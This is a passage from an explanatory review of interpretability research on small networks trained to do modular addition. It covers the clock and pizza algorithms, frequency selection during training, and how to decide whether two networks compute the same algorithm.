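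The neuron therefore responds most strongly to its preferred inputs and adds the most to the logit for their sum. Suppose n = 7, k = 1, and the preferred inputs are 2 and 4, so the neuron most supports the answer 6. For 2 + 4, the neuron's input is 2, the highest possible value. For 3 + 3, it is 1.25. For 4 + 2, it is −0.45, so ReLU sets the neuron's output to zero even though the answer is still 6. Other neurons with the same frequency but different preferred inputs have to cover such cases. Together, a large enough group of these neurons adds roughly cos(w(a + b − c)) to the logit for c.

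The neurons that Yip and colleagues found in constant-attention networks are the special case in which a neuron prefers the same value for both inputs. If that value is a₀, the neuron supports the answer 2a₀, which is their angle-doubling rule.

Nanda and colleagues had described their transformer's neurons differently, with a formula that contains products of a wave in a and a wave in b. The two descriptions apply to different points in the computation, though Moisescu-Pareja's team treats them as conflicting. Nanda and colleagues fitted the neurons' outputs, while the simple neuron describes their inputs. ReLU can turn a sum of two waves into something that contains their product, so a neuron could fit both descriptions. The teams actually disagree about how much multiplication attention performs before the signal reaches the neurons.

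To compare neurons of different frequencies, McCracken and colleagues relabel the numbers so that every frequency becomes 1. For a neuron of frequency 17 modulo 59, they list the numbers as 0, 7, 14, 21 and so on. After relabelling, a neuron from Model A, one from Model B and one from a network without attention look nearly identical, because the input to each is a single smooth wave.

### The common template

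McCracken and colleagues call the algorithm the approximate Chinese remainder theorem. A network that uses it learns a few random frequencies, and the number of frequencies grows only logarithmically with n. For each frequency, the network has simple neurons that raise the scores of different approximate cosets containing the answer. The correct answer scores highest because it is near the centre of the high-scoring stretch on every frequency's circle, while a wrong answer is far from the centre on at least some of them.

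They compare this template to breadth-first search, a standard method for exploring a network of connected points by visiting all the nearest points first. Breadth-first search is the same algorithm whether the programmer stores the points still to be visited in a queue or a linked list. In their view, the difference between averaging and multiplying is also just an implementation detail.

The template makes a numerical prediction. Suppose a network has m frequencies, chosen at random and equally strong, so the correct answer scores m. Let δ be the margin that the network needs, as a fraction of m, and ρ the probability of achieving it against every wrong answer. McCracken and colleagues derive the condition

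m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1).

For n = 59, a success probability of 0.9 and a margin parameter of 0.1, the top line is 2 × 4.08 + 2 × 1.61 = 11.37 and the bottom line is 3.45 − 1 = 2.45. The result is 4.65, so five frequencies are enough. The correct answer then scores 5, and with 90% probability every wrong answer scores below 4.5. Larger moduli need only slightly more:

| Modulus n | Value of the formula | Frequencies needed |
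|---|---|---|
| 59 | 4.65 | 5 |
| 113 | 5.18 | 6 |
| 4,999 | 8.28 | 9 |

The logarithm appears because a wrong answer is easily mistaken for the right one only if the two are close on every circle. Each extra frequency multiplies the chance of this by a factor below one, while the number of wrong answers grows only in proportion to n. The derivation is heuristic because it replaces each cosine with a parabola, which is accurate only near the peak, and assumes that all frequencies have equal strength, which is not true of trained networks.

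The analogy with the original Chinese remainder theorem is also looser than the name suggests. In the example modulo 91, neither remainder determines the answer alone, whereas with a prime modulus any single frequency does, and the others only widen the margin. McCracken and colleagues accept that a network can solve the task with a single frequency, but report that such networks are rare and have poor margins. The exact and approximate versions both combine several coarse comparisons, and in both the number of comparisons grows no faster than the logarithm of n.

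### Tests across moduli, depths and architectures

McCracken and colleagues trained networks without attention on 21 moduli from 3 to 4,999, and transformers with either constant or ordinary attention on moduli up to 4,013. The moduli included primes, powers of two and numbers with many factors. In all three kinds of network, a logarithmic curve closely fitted the number of frequencies.

Networks with one hidden layer and no learned embedding were an exception, using all of the roughly n/2 available frequencies, as earlier theoretical work had predicted. Adding either a second hidden layer or a learned embedding reduced the number to a handful. McCracken and colleagues could produce the change at will but do not know why it happens.

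They also tested whether the networks depend on simple neurons. They trained networks with one to four hidden layers at ten learning rates and many strengths of weight decay, with ten seeds for each combination. They then fitted waves to each neuron's input and replaced the real input with the fitted one. In most combinations, all ten networks kept 100% accuracy. This is stronger evidence than a good fit alone, because it means the networks can answer correctly without whatever the waves left out.

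In networks without attention, separate waves in a and b were enough for the replacement at every depth. In transformers, they were enough only in the first layer, and neurons in later layers also needed waves in the sum a + b. In networks with 512 hidden neurons, many neurons carried a weak second frequency, which faded as the team increased the width to more than 16,000. Yip and colleagues had found such second frequencies in their own 512-neuron transformers.

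McCracken and colleagues estimate that about a quarter of their runs on moduli 89 and 91 contained non-simple neurons, which mixed several frequencies, usually multiples of one another. In the network they examined, deleting a whole group of these neurons had little effect on accuracy.

Their results on exact cosets are harder to interpret. In 5,000 networks trained modulo 66, frequencies that give exact cosets were more common than others. The researchers call this strong evidence for their account because it suggests that networks tend toward using the original theorem. But across 100,000 seeds modulo 91 (7 × 13), frequencies that give exact cosets were as common as others, and the pattern was the same for the prime 89. They count this as strong evidence too, because it suggests that networks do the same thing for prime and composite moduli. Both results may be correct, because 66 has different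 factors and the team tested different architectures on it. But neither result is much of a test of the hypothesis if both a preference for exact cosets and the lack of one count as support.

A similar problem affects their theorem that simple neurons in the first layer respond only on approximate cosets. The definition of an approximate coset allows a run of any length, and any single wave is positive on a run of consecutive places, so every wave-shaped neuron satisfies it. McCracken and colleagues acknowledge this in their proof and rely on the experiments instead. The experiments do rule out some alternatives. A network that memorized the table would fail the replacement test, and one whose frequencies grew in proportion to n would depart from the predicted curve, as the networks without learned embeddings do.

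### A disc and a torus

The template allows a neuron's two preferred inputs to match or to differ. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues show that this choice determines the shape of the activity in the first hidden layer. They compared four kinds of network, all trained to add modulo 59:

- an adding network, which adds the two embeddings and passes the result to ReLU neurons
- a concatenating network, which passes the embeddings to the neurons side by side
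- a transformer with constant attention, the design of Model A
- a transformer with ordinary attention, the design of Model B

The effect of the preferences follows from the trigonometric identity behind the pizza algorithm. It turns a simple neuron's input into

2 cos(w((a − b) − (a₀ − b₀))/2) × cos(w((a + b) − (a₀ + b₀))/2).

If the preferences match, a₀ − b₀ is zero and the first factor becomes cos(w(a − b)/2), which defines the pizza. Every neuron of that frequency then receives almost no signal when the inputs are nearly opposite on the circle. If a₀ − b₀ varies from neuron to neuron, each neuron is weak at a different distance between the inputs, so other neurons can compensate.

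The geometry follows from this. When all preferences match, the input to every neuron of a given frequency depends on only two numbers, cos(wa) + cos(wb) and sin(wa) + sin(wb), which are the coordinates of the sum of the two embedded points. Across all pairs of inputs, these sums fill a disc. When the preferences are independent, the neurons together depend on four numbers, the two coordinates of a's point and the two of b's. These trace out a torus, the surface of a doughnut, on which one angle gives a and the other gives b.

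Adding a's coordinates to b's turns the four numbers into two, so the disc is a projection of the torus. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the two shapes belong to one family. They also point out that an ideal clock would produce a circle instead. Attention would already have added the angles, so all pairs with the same sum would lie at a single point, and the points for the different sums would form the circle. Their theorem excludes this circle for simple neurons whose preferences follow the same distribution for both inputs, and they say it does not occur naturally in practice.

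They checked the original networks, using the files Zhong and colleagues had released. For one frequency in each network, they collected the inputs to all its neurons and calculated the principal components. In both Model A, the pizza, and Model B, the clock, the first two components explained more than 99% of the variance and the pairs formed a disc. In a concatenating network, four components explained about 25% each, as expected for a torus.

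The neurons' outputs also followed the same pattern in both models. Total activity at that frequency was highest when the two inputs were equal and fell as they moved apart. Zhong and colleagues had treated dependence on this distance as the distinguishing feature of the pizza algorithm. Its presence in Model B, their own clock network, is the most direct evidence against a clean division between the two algorithms.

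### Comparing hundreds of networks

To find out whether the two original networks were typical, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained many more with one hidden layer. The paper's main text reports 703 networks across the four designs, but the appendix reports 703 of each design. For every neuron, they recorded the pair of inputs that produced the strongest response. They also calculated the centre of the neuron's activity over all pairs, which is less sensitive to noise. If a neuron responds most strongly to the same value in both inputs, both points lie on the diagonal where a = b.

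The researchers then compared the designs using maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of distance between two distributions that is zero when they are identical and grows as they become more different. The table gives the values in the appendix.

| Designs compared | Strongest response | Centre of activity |
|---|---|---|
| Constant and ordinary attention | 0.034 | 0.021 |
| Adding and constant attention | 0.097 | 0.058 |
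| Adding and ordinary attention | 0.124 | 0.069 |
| Concatenating and constant attention | 0.199 | 0.213 |
| Concatenating and ordinary attention | 0.172 | 0.195 |
| Adding and concatenating | 0.289 | 0.261 |

The two attention designs are by far the closest pair, and the main text puts their distances at 0.024 and 0.018. The difference between their distributions is small but statistically significant. Neurons in the adding networks lie exactly on the diagonal because the design forces them to, while those in both kinds of transformer spread out around it, slightly more with ordinary attention.

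A second comparison, which used only each neuron's distance from the diagonal, grouped the networks less clearly. Measured from the centres of activity, the transformers were as far from the adding networks (0.77 and 0.75) as from the concatenating ones (0.70 and 0.64). The exact alignment in the adding networks probably exaggerates the gap, since any spread looks large by comparison. Even so, the result fits poorly with the paper's heading that adding networks and both kinds of transformer are nearly the same.

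For deeper networks the team used Betti numbers, which describe a shape by counting its holes:

| Shape | Separate pieces | Loops | Enclosed voids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disc | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Circle | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Torus | 1 | 2 | 1 |

They estimated these numbers at every layer of networks with one, two and three hidden layers, using 100 seeds for each. In the first layer, adding networks and both kinds of transformer mostly had discs, and concatenating networks had a torus. From the second layer on, the adding networks and transformers had either a disc or a circle, while the concatenating networks had a circle. The logits of all four designs formed a circle, on which each position stands for an answer. Some logits registered as discs, but in every case they checked by hand, the method had missed a small hole.

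Ordinary attention produced fewer discs in the intermediate layers than constant attention did, but the two were otherwise almost indistinguishable. This is good evidence that they compute the answer in a broadly similar way. However, Betti numbers describe shape only coarsely and would not distinguish a pizza's disc from a dome or any other surface without holes.

### How a clock network can contain a pizza's disc

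Model A and Model B scored very differently on Zhong and colleagues' two metrics, gradient symmetricity and distance irrelevance. If both networks have the same disc, that difference needs an explanation.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues recalculated the metrics for their own networks. Distance irrelevance was fairly similar for the two kinds of attention, with a discrepancy of 0.21. Gradient symmetricity still separated them well, though not in every case, with a discrepancy of 0.77. The appendix nevertheless describes the transformers as very close to each other under all metrics and "far from vector addition". The second description is hard to reconcile with the main text, where the disc the transformers share is the disc of vector addition.

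The researchers argue that both metrics really measure whether the neurons' preferences match. Adding networks are at one extreme and concatenating networks at the other. Transformers with ordinary attention range widely between them, depending on how far their neurons get from the diagonal and how well their frequencies complement one another. A few of their neurons also respond directly to the sum a + b. Attention evidently multiplies, but Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues think it is too weak to do so for every neuron.

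The difference in gradient symmetricity probably has a further cause. The disc describes the neurons' inputs for the 3,481 pairs of numbers that the network receives, while a gradient describes the effect of moving one embedding slightly from its learned position. With ordinary attention, such a move also changes the blending weights, so moving a's embedding and moving b's can have different effects. Two networks can therefore have the same disc for all 3,481 pairs and still respond differently to small changes in the embeddings.

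Distance irrelevance depends on the final logits, which combine all frequencies and neurons, and small contributions can alter these logits considerably. In the network that Yip and colleagues studied most closely, a weak second frequency was enough to make a pizza's logits resemble a clock's. The metric also exaggerates small changes, because when the logits barely depend on distance, any remaining unevenness produces a high score.

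One earlier result is harder to reconcile with the disc. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in Model B's embedding, the logits of the correct answers still did not vary with the distance between the inputs. With an exact disc, those logits should have dropped for nearly opposite pairs, because the neurons' inputs contain no information about the sum at the disc's centre. Something outside the disc must have contributed to these logits, most likely the products that attention computes, which Nanda and colleagues had found at two of their network's five frequencies. The tests are not perfectly comparable, because removing circles from the embedding also changes the attention.

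The disc may explain more than 99% of the variance in the neurons' inputs and still omit something important. In the permutation network that Chughtai and colleagues decoded, the part that carried the answer made up only a small share of the variance in the relevant neurons. McCracken and colleagues' replacement test suggests that simple neurons are usually enough for correct predictions, but it measured accuracy rather than margins. A more decisive experiment would remove everything except the disc from Model B and measure whether its logits then depend on distance as they do in a pizza network.

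### One algorithm or one family

The case for a single algorithm uses two kinds of simplification, relabelling the numbers and projecting the torus onto a disc, and the second is less safe. Relabelling is reversible, so two networks that match after relabelling differ only in names. Projection is not always reversible. On a 12-number clock face, for example, the pairs of opposite numbers are different points on the torus but all land on the centre of the disc. With an odd modulus, the disc still determines which two numbers went in, though not their order. But it crowds nearly opposite pairs together at the centre, which is the weakness of the pizza algorithm. The concatenating network avoids this weakness because it keeps the torus.

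In *The Discrete-Log Clock*, Nguyen (2026) shows how relabelling can reveal that two algorithms are the same. Earlier researchers had found that transformers trained on modular multiplication used all frequencies, unlike those trained on addition. Nguyen trained a transformer to multiply modulo 113 and relabelled each non-zero number by its exponent as a power of 3, which turns multiplication into addition modulo 112. In the usual order, none of the 512 neurons had more than 85% of its variation at one frequency. In the new order, 496 did, and the embedding was concentrated on four frequencies. The transformer's method for multiplication had looked different, but it was addition on relabelled numbers. The projection from torus to disc does not show that the concatenating network and the transformers match in this strong sense.

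Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also propose that all four designs approximate the same map from the torus to the circle. This map is the pair of identities from the second step of the clock algorithm, which take the points for a and b to the point for a + b. But the map is modular addition in geometric form, so any network that places its inputs and answers on circles must approximate it to add correctly. Sharing the map is therefore little evidence that two networks use the same intermediate steps, which are what distinguish one algorithm from another.

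The template of McCracken and colleagues has the same difficulty in a milder form. In an appendix, they discuss three levels that the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished: what problem a system solves, how it solves it, and how the physical system carries this out. They place their shared solution at the first level, although they call it an abstract algorithm. If so, two networks could share the template and still use different algorithms at the second level. A sufficiently abstract template can describe almost any two correct solutions. "Make several coarse comparisons and combine them" would also describe the coset neurons in permutation networks, and McCracken and colleagues conjecture that approximate cosets will appear in networks trained on any group. They tested only modular addition and relied on Stander and colleagues for permutations.

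Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues write in *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition* that both kinds of transformer contain pizza-like neurons in the first layer and clock-like combinations of a and b in later layers and the logits. This leaves room for a more modest conclusion, that the clock and the pizza are partial descriptions of one process rather than rival circuits. The process starts with something close to a sum of two points and ends with something close to a sum of two angles. The evidence supports this for most of the transformers that the two teams trained, but designs that keep the torus still differ from designs that flatten it, and the networks still differ in how evenly they treat their inputs.

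The evidence also covers a limited set of networks. Apart from Models A and B, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained their own networks, using 90% of the pairs instead of 80% and a different learning rate and weight decay for each kind of attention. They compared the two ends of the attention-rate scale under those settings, but did not repeat the earlier survey of the range in between, where the metrics had changed sharply.

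Most networks in that survey did not have circular embeddings. McCracken and colleagues say they have solved the problem these networks pose, but their explanation of the looping curves covers only embeddings whose components are pure waves. The replacement test is more relevant here, because the team did not select networks for circularity and still found simple neurons nearly everywhere. Nobody has yet reported applying the test to the networks that Zhong and colleagues set aside.

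### Reception in 2026

Researchers have not settled on one description. Nguyen credits McCracken's team with unifying all known algorithms for addition, but also cites Zhong and colleagues as evidence that different architectures can yield different solutions. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) still describes trained networks as split between the clock and a "qualitatively different" pizza. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) also treat the pizza as an alternative computation, and report finding no sign of it in their modular addition networks. The main networks in their study had no attention and received the two inputs side by side, like the concatenating design, so both camps would expect no pizzas there.

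The simple neuron is less controversial, and accepting it does not require deciding how many algorithms there are. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) treats single-frequency neurons with aligned phases as an established finding and sets out to measure how they combine into a complete solution in fully connected networks.

*Attacking the Representation Manifold* builds on the map from the torus to the circle. The paper describes experiments to find small changes to the embeddings that make a network give wrong answers. The most effective changes are concentrated on the frequencies the network uses, and an attack designed for one network works better on another the more frequencies the two share. Networks that count as identical under the template can therefore have different weaknesses, depending on which frequencies each learned.

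## 2023 to 2026: why a training run ends with one mechanism rather than another

Reverse engineering shows what a trained network computes, but not why training led to that computation when other frequencies, or many more of them, would have given the same answers. Theoretical work on this question began in January 2023, with a network simple enough for one researcher to write down its weights by hand.

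### A solution that uses every frequency

*Grokking modular arithmetic* (Gromov, 2023) studied a network with one hidden layer and no attention, biases or learned embedding. Each neuron has a separate weight for each possible value of a and each possible value of b. For a given pair, it adds the two corresponding weights and squares the sum, whereas earlier networks used ReLU.

In Gromov's solution, each neuron has one frequency, and all its weights follow waves of that frequency:

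- its weight for the first input a is cos(wa + φ₁)
- its weight for the second input b is cos(wb + φ₂)
- its output weight for the answer c is cos(wc + φ₃), where φ₃ = φ₁ + φ₂

The numbers φ₁, φ₂ and φ₃ are phases, which shift a wave sideways. These are essentially the simple neurons that McCracken and colleagues described two years later. Squaring does the multiplication, because the square of a sum of two waves contains a wave in the sum of the angles:

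(cos x + cos y)² = 1 + ½ cos 2x + ½ cos 2y + cos(x + y) + cos(x − y)

The useful term is cos(x + y). Because of the condition on the phases, every neuron turns it into the same contribution to the logit of c, ½ cos(w(a + b − c)), and these contributions add up. The other terms keep phases that differ from neuron to neuron, so they nearly cancel if φ₁ and φ₂ are random and there are enough neurons.

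Gromov's solution uses all the available frequencies, so every wrong answer gets the same score. With p = 7 there are three frequencies, so the correct answer scores 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 and each wrong answer scores exactly −0.5. With only one frequency, the correct answer scores 1 and the nearest wrong answers score 0.62.

Gromov then trained networks of this design. Plain gradient descent and AdamW, a training method with weight decay, both produced nearly the same solution, with periodic weights and phases that roughly satisfied the condition. The trained networks needed fewer neurons for perfect accuracy than the formula with random phases, because training can adjust the phases to cancel better. Extra neurons added more copies of each frequency with different phases, but no new features.

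### Why the largest margin favours this solution

In *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023) asked why training should prefer such a solution to others that fit the table equally well. They started from an existing theorem that, when weight decay is very weak, the network with the best trade-off between low loss and small weights is the one with the largest margin for its total weight size. The margin here is the smallest over all p² pairs.

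For Gromov's design with at least 4(p − 1) neurons, they proved that every network with the largest possible margin has two properties:

- Each neuron uses a single frequency and satisfies the phase condition.
- Every one of the (p − 1)/2 frequencies occurs in at least one neuron.

The first property holds because each frequency in a neuron adds to the margin, averaged over all pairs and all wrong answers, in proportion to the product of its strengths in the weights for a, the weights for b and the output weights. Suppose a neuron divides a fixed total of squared weight evenly between two frequencies. Each strength falls to 71% of what it would have been with one frequency, so each product falls to 35%. The two products together come to 71%, so the neuron adds 29% less to the margin than it would with one frequency.

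The second property holds because, at the largest margin, all wrong answers to a given sum must score the same. That requires every frequency, as in the example with p = 7.

The theorem describes the best solution but does not guarantee that training reaches it. It also assumes a squaring activation function, training on the complete addition table, and an unusual measure of weight size that sums the cubes of the neurons' sizes instead of their squares. In experiments that met these conditions, the neurons became almost perfectly single-frequency. With ReLU and ordinary weight decay, a typical neuron had about 90% of its squared weight at one frequency, so the conclusion seems to hold approximately even when the theorem's assumptions are not met.

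Morwani and colleagues similarly proved that, for some other groups, including S5, the best network uses every irreducible representation except the trivial one. For S5 the theorem requires 1,190 neurons. Chughtai and colleagues' networks had 128, which may be one reason they learned only some of the representations.

### Why networks with embeddings use fewer

A shortage of neurons can't explain why the modular addition transformers use so few frequencies. The theorem requires 448 neurons for p = 113, and Nanda and colleagues' transformer had 512 but relied on only five frequencies. McCracken and colleagues traced the difference to the learned embedding but didn't find out why it has this effect.

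Weight decay is a plausible reason. In Gromov's design, each neuron stores its own waves, so weight decay penalizes a neuron with a new frequency no more than another copy of an old one. With a learned embedding, all neurons read from one shared table, and each new frequency takes up two more directions in it. Weight decay on the table and on the layer that reads it tends to penalize these extra directions.

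*Beyond Neural Collapse* (Tan, Gai and Zhang, 2026) compares two extreme ways to represent p answers. One puts them all at equal distances from each other, as a code with every frequency at equal strength does, and takes p − 1 dimensions (96 for p = 97). The other puts them on a single circle, which takes two dimensions. The spread-out code has a lower loss, but the difference stays bounded as p grows, whereas the circle reduces the weight penalty by an amount that grows in proportion to p. By this estimate, the circle is better overall once weight decay exceeds a threshold of order 1/p.

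This explains why a network would use few frequencies but not why it uses, say, five. Tan and colleagues did not compare the intermediate codes that most networks learn, which have several circles. Presumably the number is a compromise between keeping the weights small, which favours fewer circles, and increasing the margin, which favours more. The logarithmic formula of McCracken and colleagues indicates how few are enough.

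### How one frequency takes over a neuron

Neither margins nor weight penalties determine which frequency a particular neuron will have. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (February 2026), Jianliang He and three colleagues at Yale explain what does by following the weights during training. Their main network adds modulo 23 and has 512 ReLU neurons, no attention and no learned embedding. Each neuron uses the same weights for both inputs.

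A neuron's random starting weights are a mixture of all 11 frequencies. Four numbers describe each frequency's part in the mixture: the size α and phase φ of its wave in the input weights, and the size β and phase ψ of its wave in the output weights. Because both inputs share one phase, Gromov's condition becomes ψ = 2φ, the angle-doubling rule that Yip and colleagues found. The misalignment D = 2φ − ψ measures how far a frequency is from satisfying this rule.

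The Yale team derived equations for these quantities under four assumptions:

- The neurons square their inputs.
- The network trains on the complete table.
- The starting weights are very small.
- Training proceeds in infinitely small steps.

While the weights are tiny, the network gives all answers nearly the same probability, so the neurons hardly affect each other's training. Waves of different frequencies don't interfere with each other either. Each frequency in each neuron therefore develops on its own, approximately as follows:

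- α grows at the rate 2pαβ cos D
- β grows at the rate pα² cos D
- D changes at the rate −p(4β + α²/β) sin D

(The main text of the paper has a minus sign inside the last bracket, but its formulas for the two phases give a plus, and so does its proof.)

The contest inside a neuron then runs like this:

1. The input and output phases turn until D reaches zero.
2. A frequency with D below 90° grows from the start. One with D above 90° shrinks until its phases have turned far enough, because cos D is negative.
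3. The larger a frequency gets, the faster it grows, so small early leads become enormous.
4. One frequency ends up with nearly all of the neuron's weight.

If three frequencies start at the same size with misalignments of 0°, 30° and 60°, the equations predict that when the first has grown 100-fold, the second will have grown about 29-fold and the third about 9-fold. Starting size can matter more than alignment, because a frequency that starts 10% larger but 60° out of line still outgrows one that starts perfectly aligned.

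The Yale team proved that if all frequencies in a neuron start at exactly the same size, then with high probability the one with the smallest misalignment comes to dominate. For unequal starting sizes, the team relied on simulations, which showed an advantage for frequencies that start larger and better aligned.

With ReLU, the single-frequency pattern is only approximate. Training also produces components at multiples of the main frequency, and their size falls off roughly as the square of the multiple. Only odd multiples appear in the input weights, so the theory doesn't account for the weak second frequency, at exactly twice the main one, that Yip and colleagues found in the inputs of most neurons in their transformers.

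The competition also begins before the network generalizes. When the Yale team trained on 75% of the table, each neuron's leading frequency was already emerging at the end of the memorization phase, mixed with remnants of the others that weight decay later removed. Such changes may barely show in the training loss. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026) trained 20 ReLU networks with a specialized method in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*. They found a period in which the training loss varied by less than 8% while accuracy on unseen sums rose from zero to above 90%.

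### What the seed determines

The seed sets the starting sizes and phases, so it determines the outcome in every neuron, but different seeds don't necessarily give different mechanisms. On the complete table no frequency has an advantage, so each neuron is equally likely to end up with any of them. With 512 neurons and 11 frequencies, each frequency gets about 47 neurons under any seed. Two such networks differ mainly in which neurons have which frequency, and reordering the neurons removes most of that difference. He and colleagues saw the same even spread in a network of 1,024 neurons that adds modulo 15.

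The set of frequencies varies with the seed only if the network has few neurons. For p = 113, a network with 512 neurons that each pick one of the 56 frequencies at random has less than a 1% chance of missing any. With 128 neurons, it would miss five or six on average, and the seed would determine which ones.

A learned embedding makes the seed matter more, because all neurons then depend on the few frequencies that survive in the shared table. *Survival of the Fittest Representation* (2024) isolated the effect of the embedding's starting values by training 50 networks from each of ten starting embeddings. Each network had new starting values for its other weights and a new choice of training sums. Frequencies that were stronger in the starting embedding survived more often, with a correlation of 0.85.

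In another test, they started networks with all but two frequencies almost absent. The stronger of the two always survived, and the other survived more often the stronger they made it. In some networks, however, a frequency that had started near zero grew back, which the researchers could not explain. Starting strength therefore predicts survival well but not perfectly, as one would expect if the other weights and the training sums also have some influence.

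Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, examined how the choice of training sums affects the outcome. They derived equations similar to the Yale team's from the statistics of the training data, without assuming that waves were the right description. By their estimate, leaving part of the table out of the training data adds a random disturbance that averages zero and shrinks as p grows. This suggests that the starting weights matter more than the choice of sums when p is large, although the estimate holds only while the weights are small.

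Their equations also show how weight decay selects neurons. Without decay, each frequency in a neuron would start to grow explosively after a certain time, which depends on its starting sizes and phases. Decay shrinks the weights in the meantime, so a frequency that would take too long never starts this growth. If this happens to every frequency in a neuron, the neuron fades to zero. In the experiments, most neurons did fade, and those that grew had concentrated on one frequency. At the highest decay setting, training failed, as it would if every neuron faded.

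*Vanishing Initialization Turns Diagonal Tensor Gradient Flow into Greedy Matching* (2026) provides evidence that the starting weights matter in another simplified model, whose neurons multiply their inputs directly. In the limit where the starting weights approach zero, the model learns frequencies one after another, in an order that depends on the random start.

The training method also affects how many frequencies a network relies on. Sager and colleagues trained networks to add modulo 31, which allows 15 frequencies, and counted how many of the strongest they had to keep to recover 95% of the original accuracy. The average was 6.7 for networks trained in the standard way and 9.3 for networks trained with an alternative learning rule called DFC. But networks trained with different rules agreed with each other about as well as networks that differed only in their seed.

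Researchers have adapted their methods to this variation. For example, *Nonconformal Distortion and Local Orientation Reversal in the Fourier Circuit* (2026) reports measurements on six retrained transformers, using the five strongest frequencies selected separately for each. It counts a result as replicated if the measurements agree, even if the frequencies differ.

### A neuron that does not settle on one frequency

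In August 2026, *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (Memana, 2026) disproved a stronger claim about neurons and frequencies. The claim concerns a network with a single ReLU neuron that trains on the complete table without weight decay. According to the claim, if the neuron is active for at least one pair at the start, then with probability one over random starting weights, its weights end up with a single frequency.

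The counterexample works for every prime from 5 upwards:

1. At the start, the neuron is active only for the pair 0 + 0, and its output weight for the correct answer, 0, is lower than for all the others.
2. The neuron's activity makes the correct answer less likely, so gradient descent reduces that activity.
3. The activity reaches zero before the output weights have corrected themselves. The neuron is now inactive for every pair, so it receives no further training signal and its weights stay as they are.

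The remaining input weights have one value for the number 0 and another for all other numbers. This spike contains every frequency equally, so each accounts for 2/(p − 1) of the total, which is half for p = 5 but less than 2% for p = 113. Slightly different starting weights lead to a similar result, so the failure has a positive probability. In an appendix drafted by the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol, Memana adds a case in which the neuron stays active forever but memorizes a single entry of the table, again with all frequencies equal.

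The result shows that training on modular addition does not always force an active ReLU neuron onto one frequency. It does not contradict the theorem of Morwani and colleagues, which applies to networks with at least 4(p − 1) neurons, or that of the Yale team, which assumes squaring and very small starting weights. It is also consistent with the experiments, in which nearly all neurons in large networks settle on one frequency. A wide network can still work with a few dead neurons, and the S5 network that Chughtai and colleagues decoded had two.

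The proof also doesn't show that such failures are common. The starting point it describes, with only one active pair out of p², is very unlikely when p is large. The question remains open for activation functions that never reach exactly zero, and the proofs don't cover widely used training methods such as Adam.

### The same circuit inside a larger task

All these theories concern networks that only add. Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026), in *Assign and Add*, investigated whether a network learns the same method when addition is only part of its task. They trained a two-layer transformer on sequences of variable assignments, such as b = 17, followed by a sum to compute modulo 59, such as b + 19. They left about 30% of the number pairs out of the training data in every form, whether written as numbers or as variables.

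The transformer learned to add plain numbers first and to look up variables later. In the finished network, attention finds the two numbers and passes them to one layer of 512 neurons, which adds them. The inputs to these neurons closely match the sums of two waves in Gromov's solution. When Exoo and colleagues fed all pairs of numbers directly into this part of the network, it got 99.94% of the sums right. The same part handles numbers and variables, so the larger task did not produce a new way to add. However, the detailed analysis covers only one training run.

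The result is also relevant to the dispute about the clock and the pizza. This transformer's neurons receive little more than the sum of two vectors, one for each number, although its ordinary attention could in principle be used to multiply. Both vectors come from the same map. Each neuron must therefore respond in nearly the same way to both numbers, as in the pizza algorithm. Exoo and colleagues did not test for either algorithm.

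### Which frequency, and which kind of algorithm

Starting weights largely explain which frequency a neuron or an embedding ends up with. Theory explains much less about which kind of algorithm a network learns, because the network's design largely settles this before training begins. For example, Gromov and Morwani's team both gave their neurons separate weights for a and b, which preserves the torus.

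The Yale team's shared weights instead give the network the pizza algorithm's weakness. When every frequency is present, this weakness takes a different form, in which the wrong answers 2a and 2b each get half the correct answer's bonus. For 2 + 4 modulo 7, the correct answer, 6, scores 2.5, while 4 and 1 each score 0.75 and the rest score −1. In Gromov's solution, the random phases cancel the false peaks at 2a and 2b.

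The group theorem of Morwani and colleagues leaves a similar gap. It shows that each neuron uses a single representation, but not whether the neuron's weights are constant on cosets.

A theory of why a network learns the clock rather than the pizza would have to cover networks that can learn either. So far the evidence comes from experiments such as those of Zhong and colleagues, in which the attention rate and the width shifted the outcome. They needed several attempts to get a pizza from a wide network with ordinary attention, so the starting weights may influence which kind of algorithm a network learns as well as which frequencies it uses. The equations for competing frequencies leave out attention, so they cannot be used to explain why that attempt differed from the others.

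## 2025 to 2026: what makes two computations the same algorithm

The two sides of the clock and pizza dispute disagree about how much two computations can differ and still count as one algorithm, though they largely agree about what the networks contain. Researchers have four main ways to test whether two networks use the same algorithm. They can compare the networks' outputs, compare their internal activity, try to combine parts of one with parts of the other, or change something partway through each computation and check whether both networks respond as a proposed algorithm predicts.

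Comparing predictions is the weakest test, since every network that adds correctly passes it, including one that has memorized the whole addition table. Comparing logits is too strict. It separates the original pizza network (Model A) from the original clock network (Model B), but it would also separate two clock networks that differ only in their frequencies.

### Similar activity

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out how loosely activity and function are connected in a very simple kind of network. It has one hidden layer and no ReLU, so it can only compute weighted sums. Here are two such networks that add x and y:

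- The hidden neurons hold x and y, and the output adds them.
- The hidden neurons hold x + y and y, and the output copies the x + y neuron.

Both networks output 1 for the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1). In the upper network, these inputs produce the activities (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are at right angles. In the lower one, they produce (1, 0) and (1, 1), which are 45° apart. In general, the output weights can undo any invertible mixing of the hidden neurons. To show how much freedom this leaves, Braun and colleagues chose weights that made the hidden activity form the shape of an elephant while the network still solved its task perfectly. They then adjusted a ReLU network trained on handwritten digits until its activity for 1,024 images resembled a picture of two elephants, without changing the label it gave any training image.

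High similarity can also be misleading. A common measure of similarity is how well a linear formula predicts one network's activity from another's. In Braun and colleagues' simulations, this score depended mainly on each network's type of solution, and only slightly on whether the networks computed the same function.

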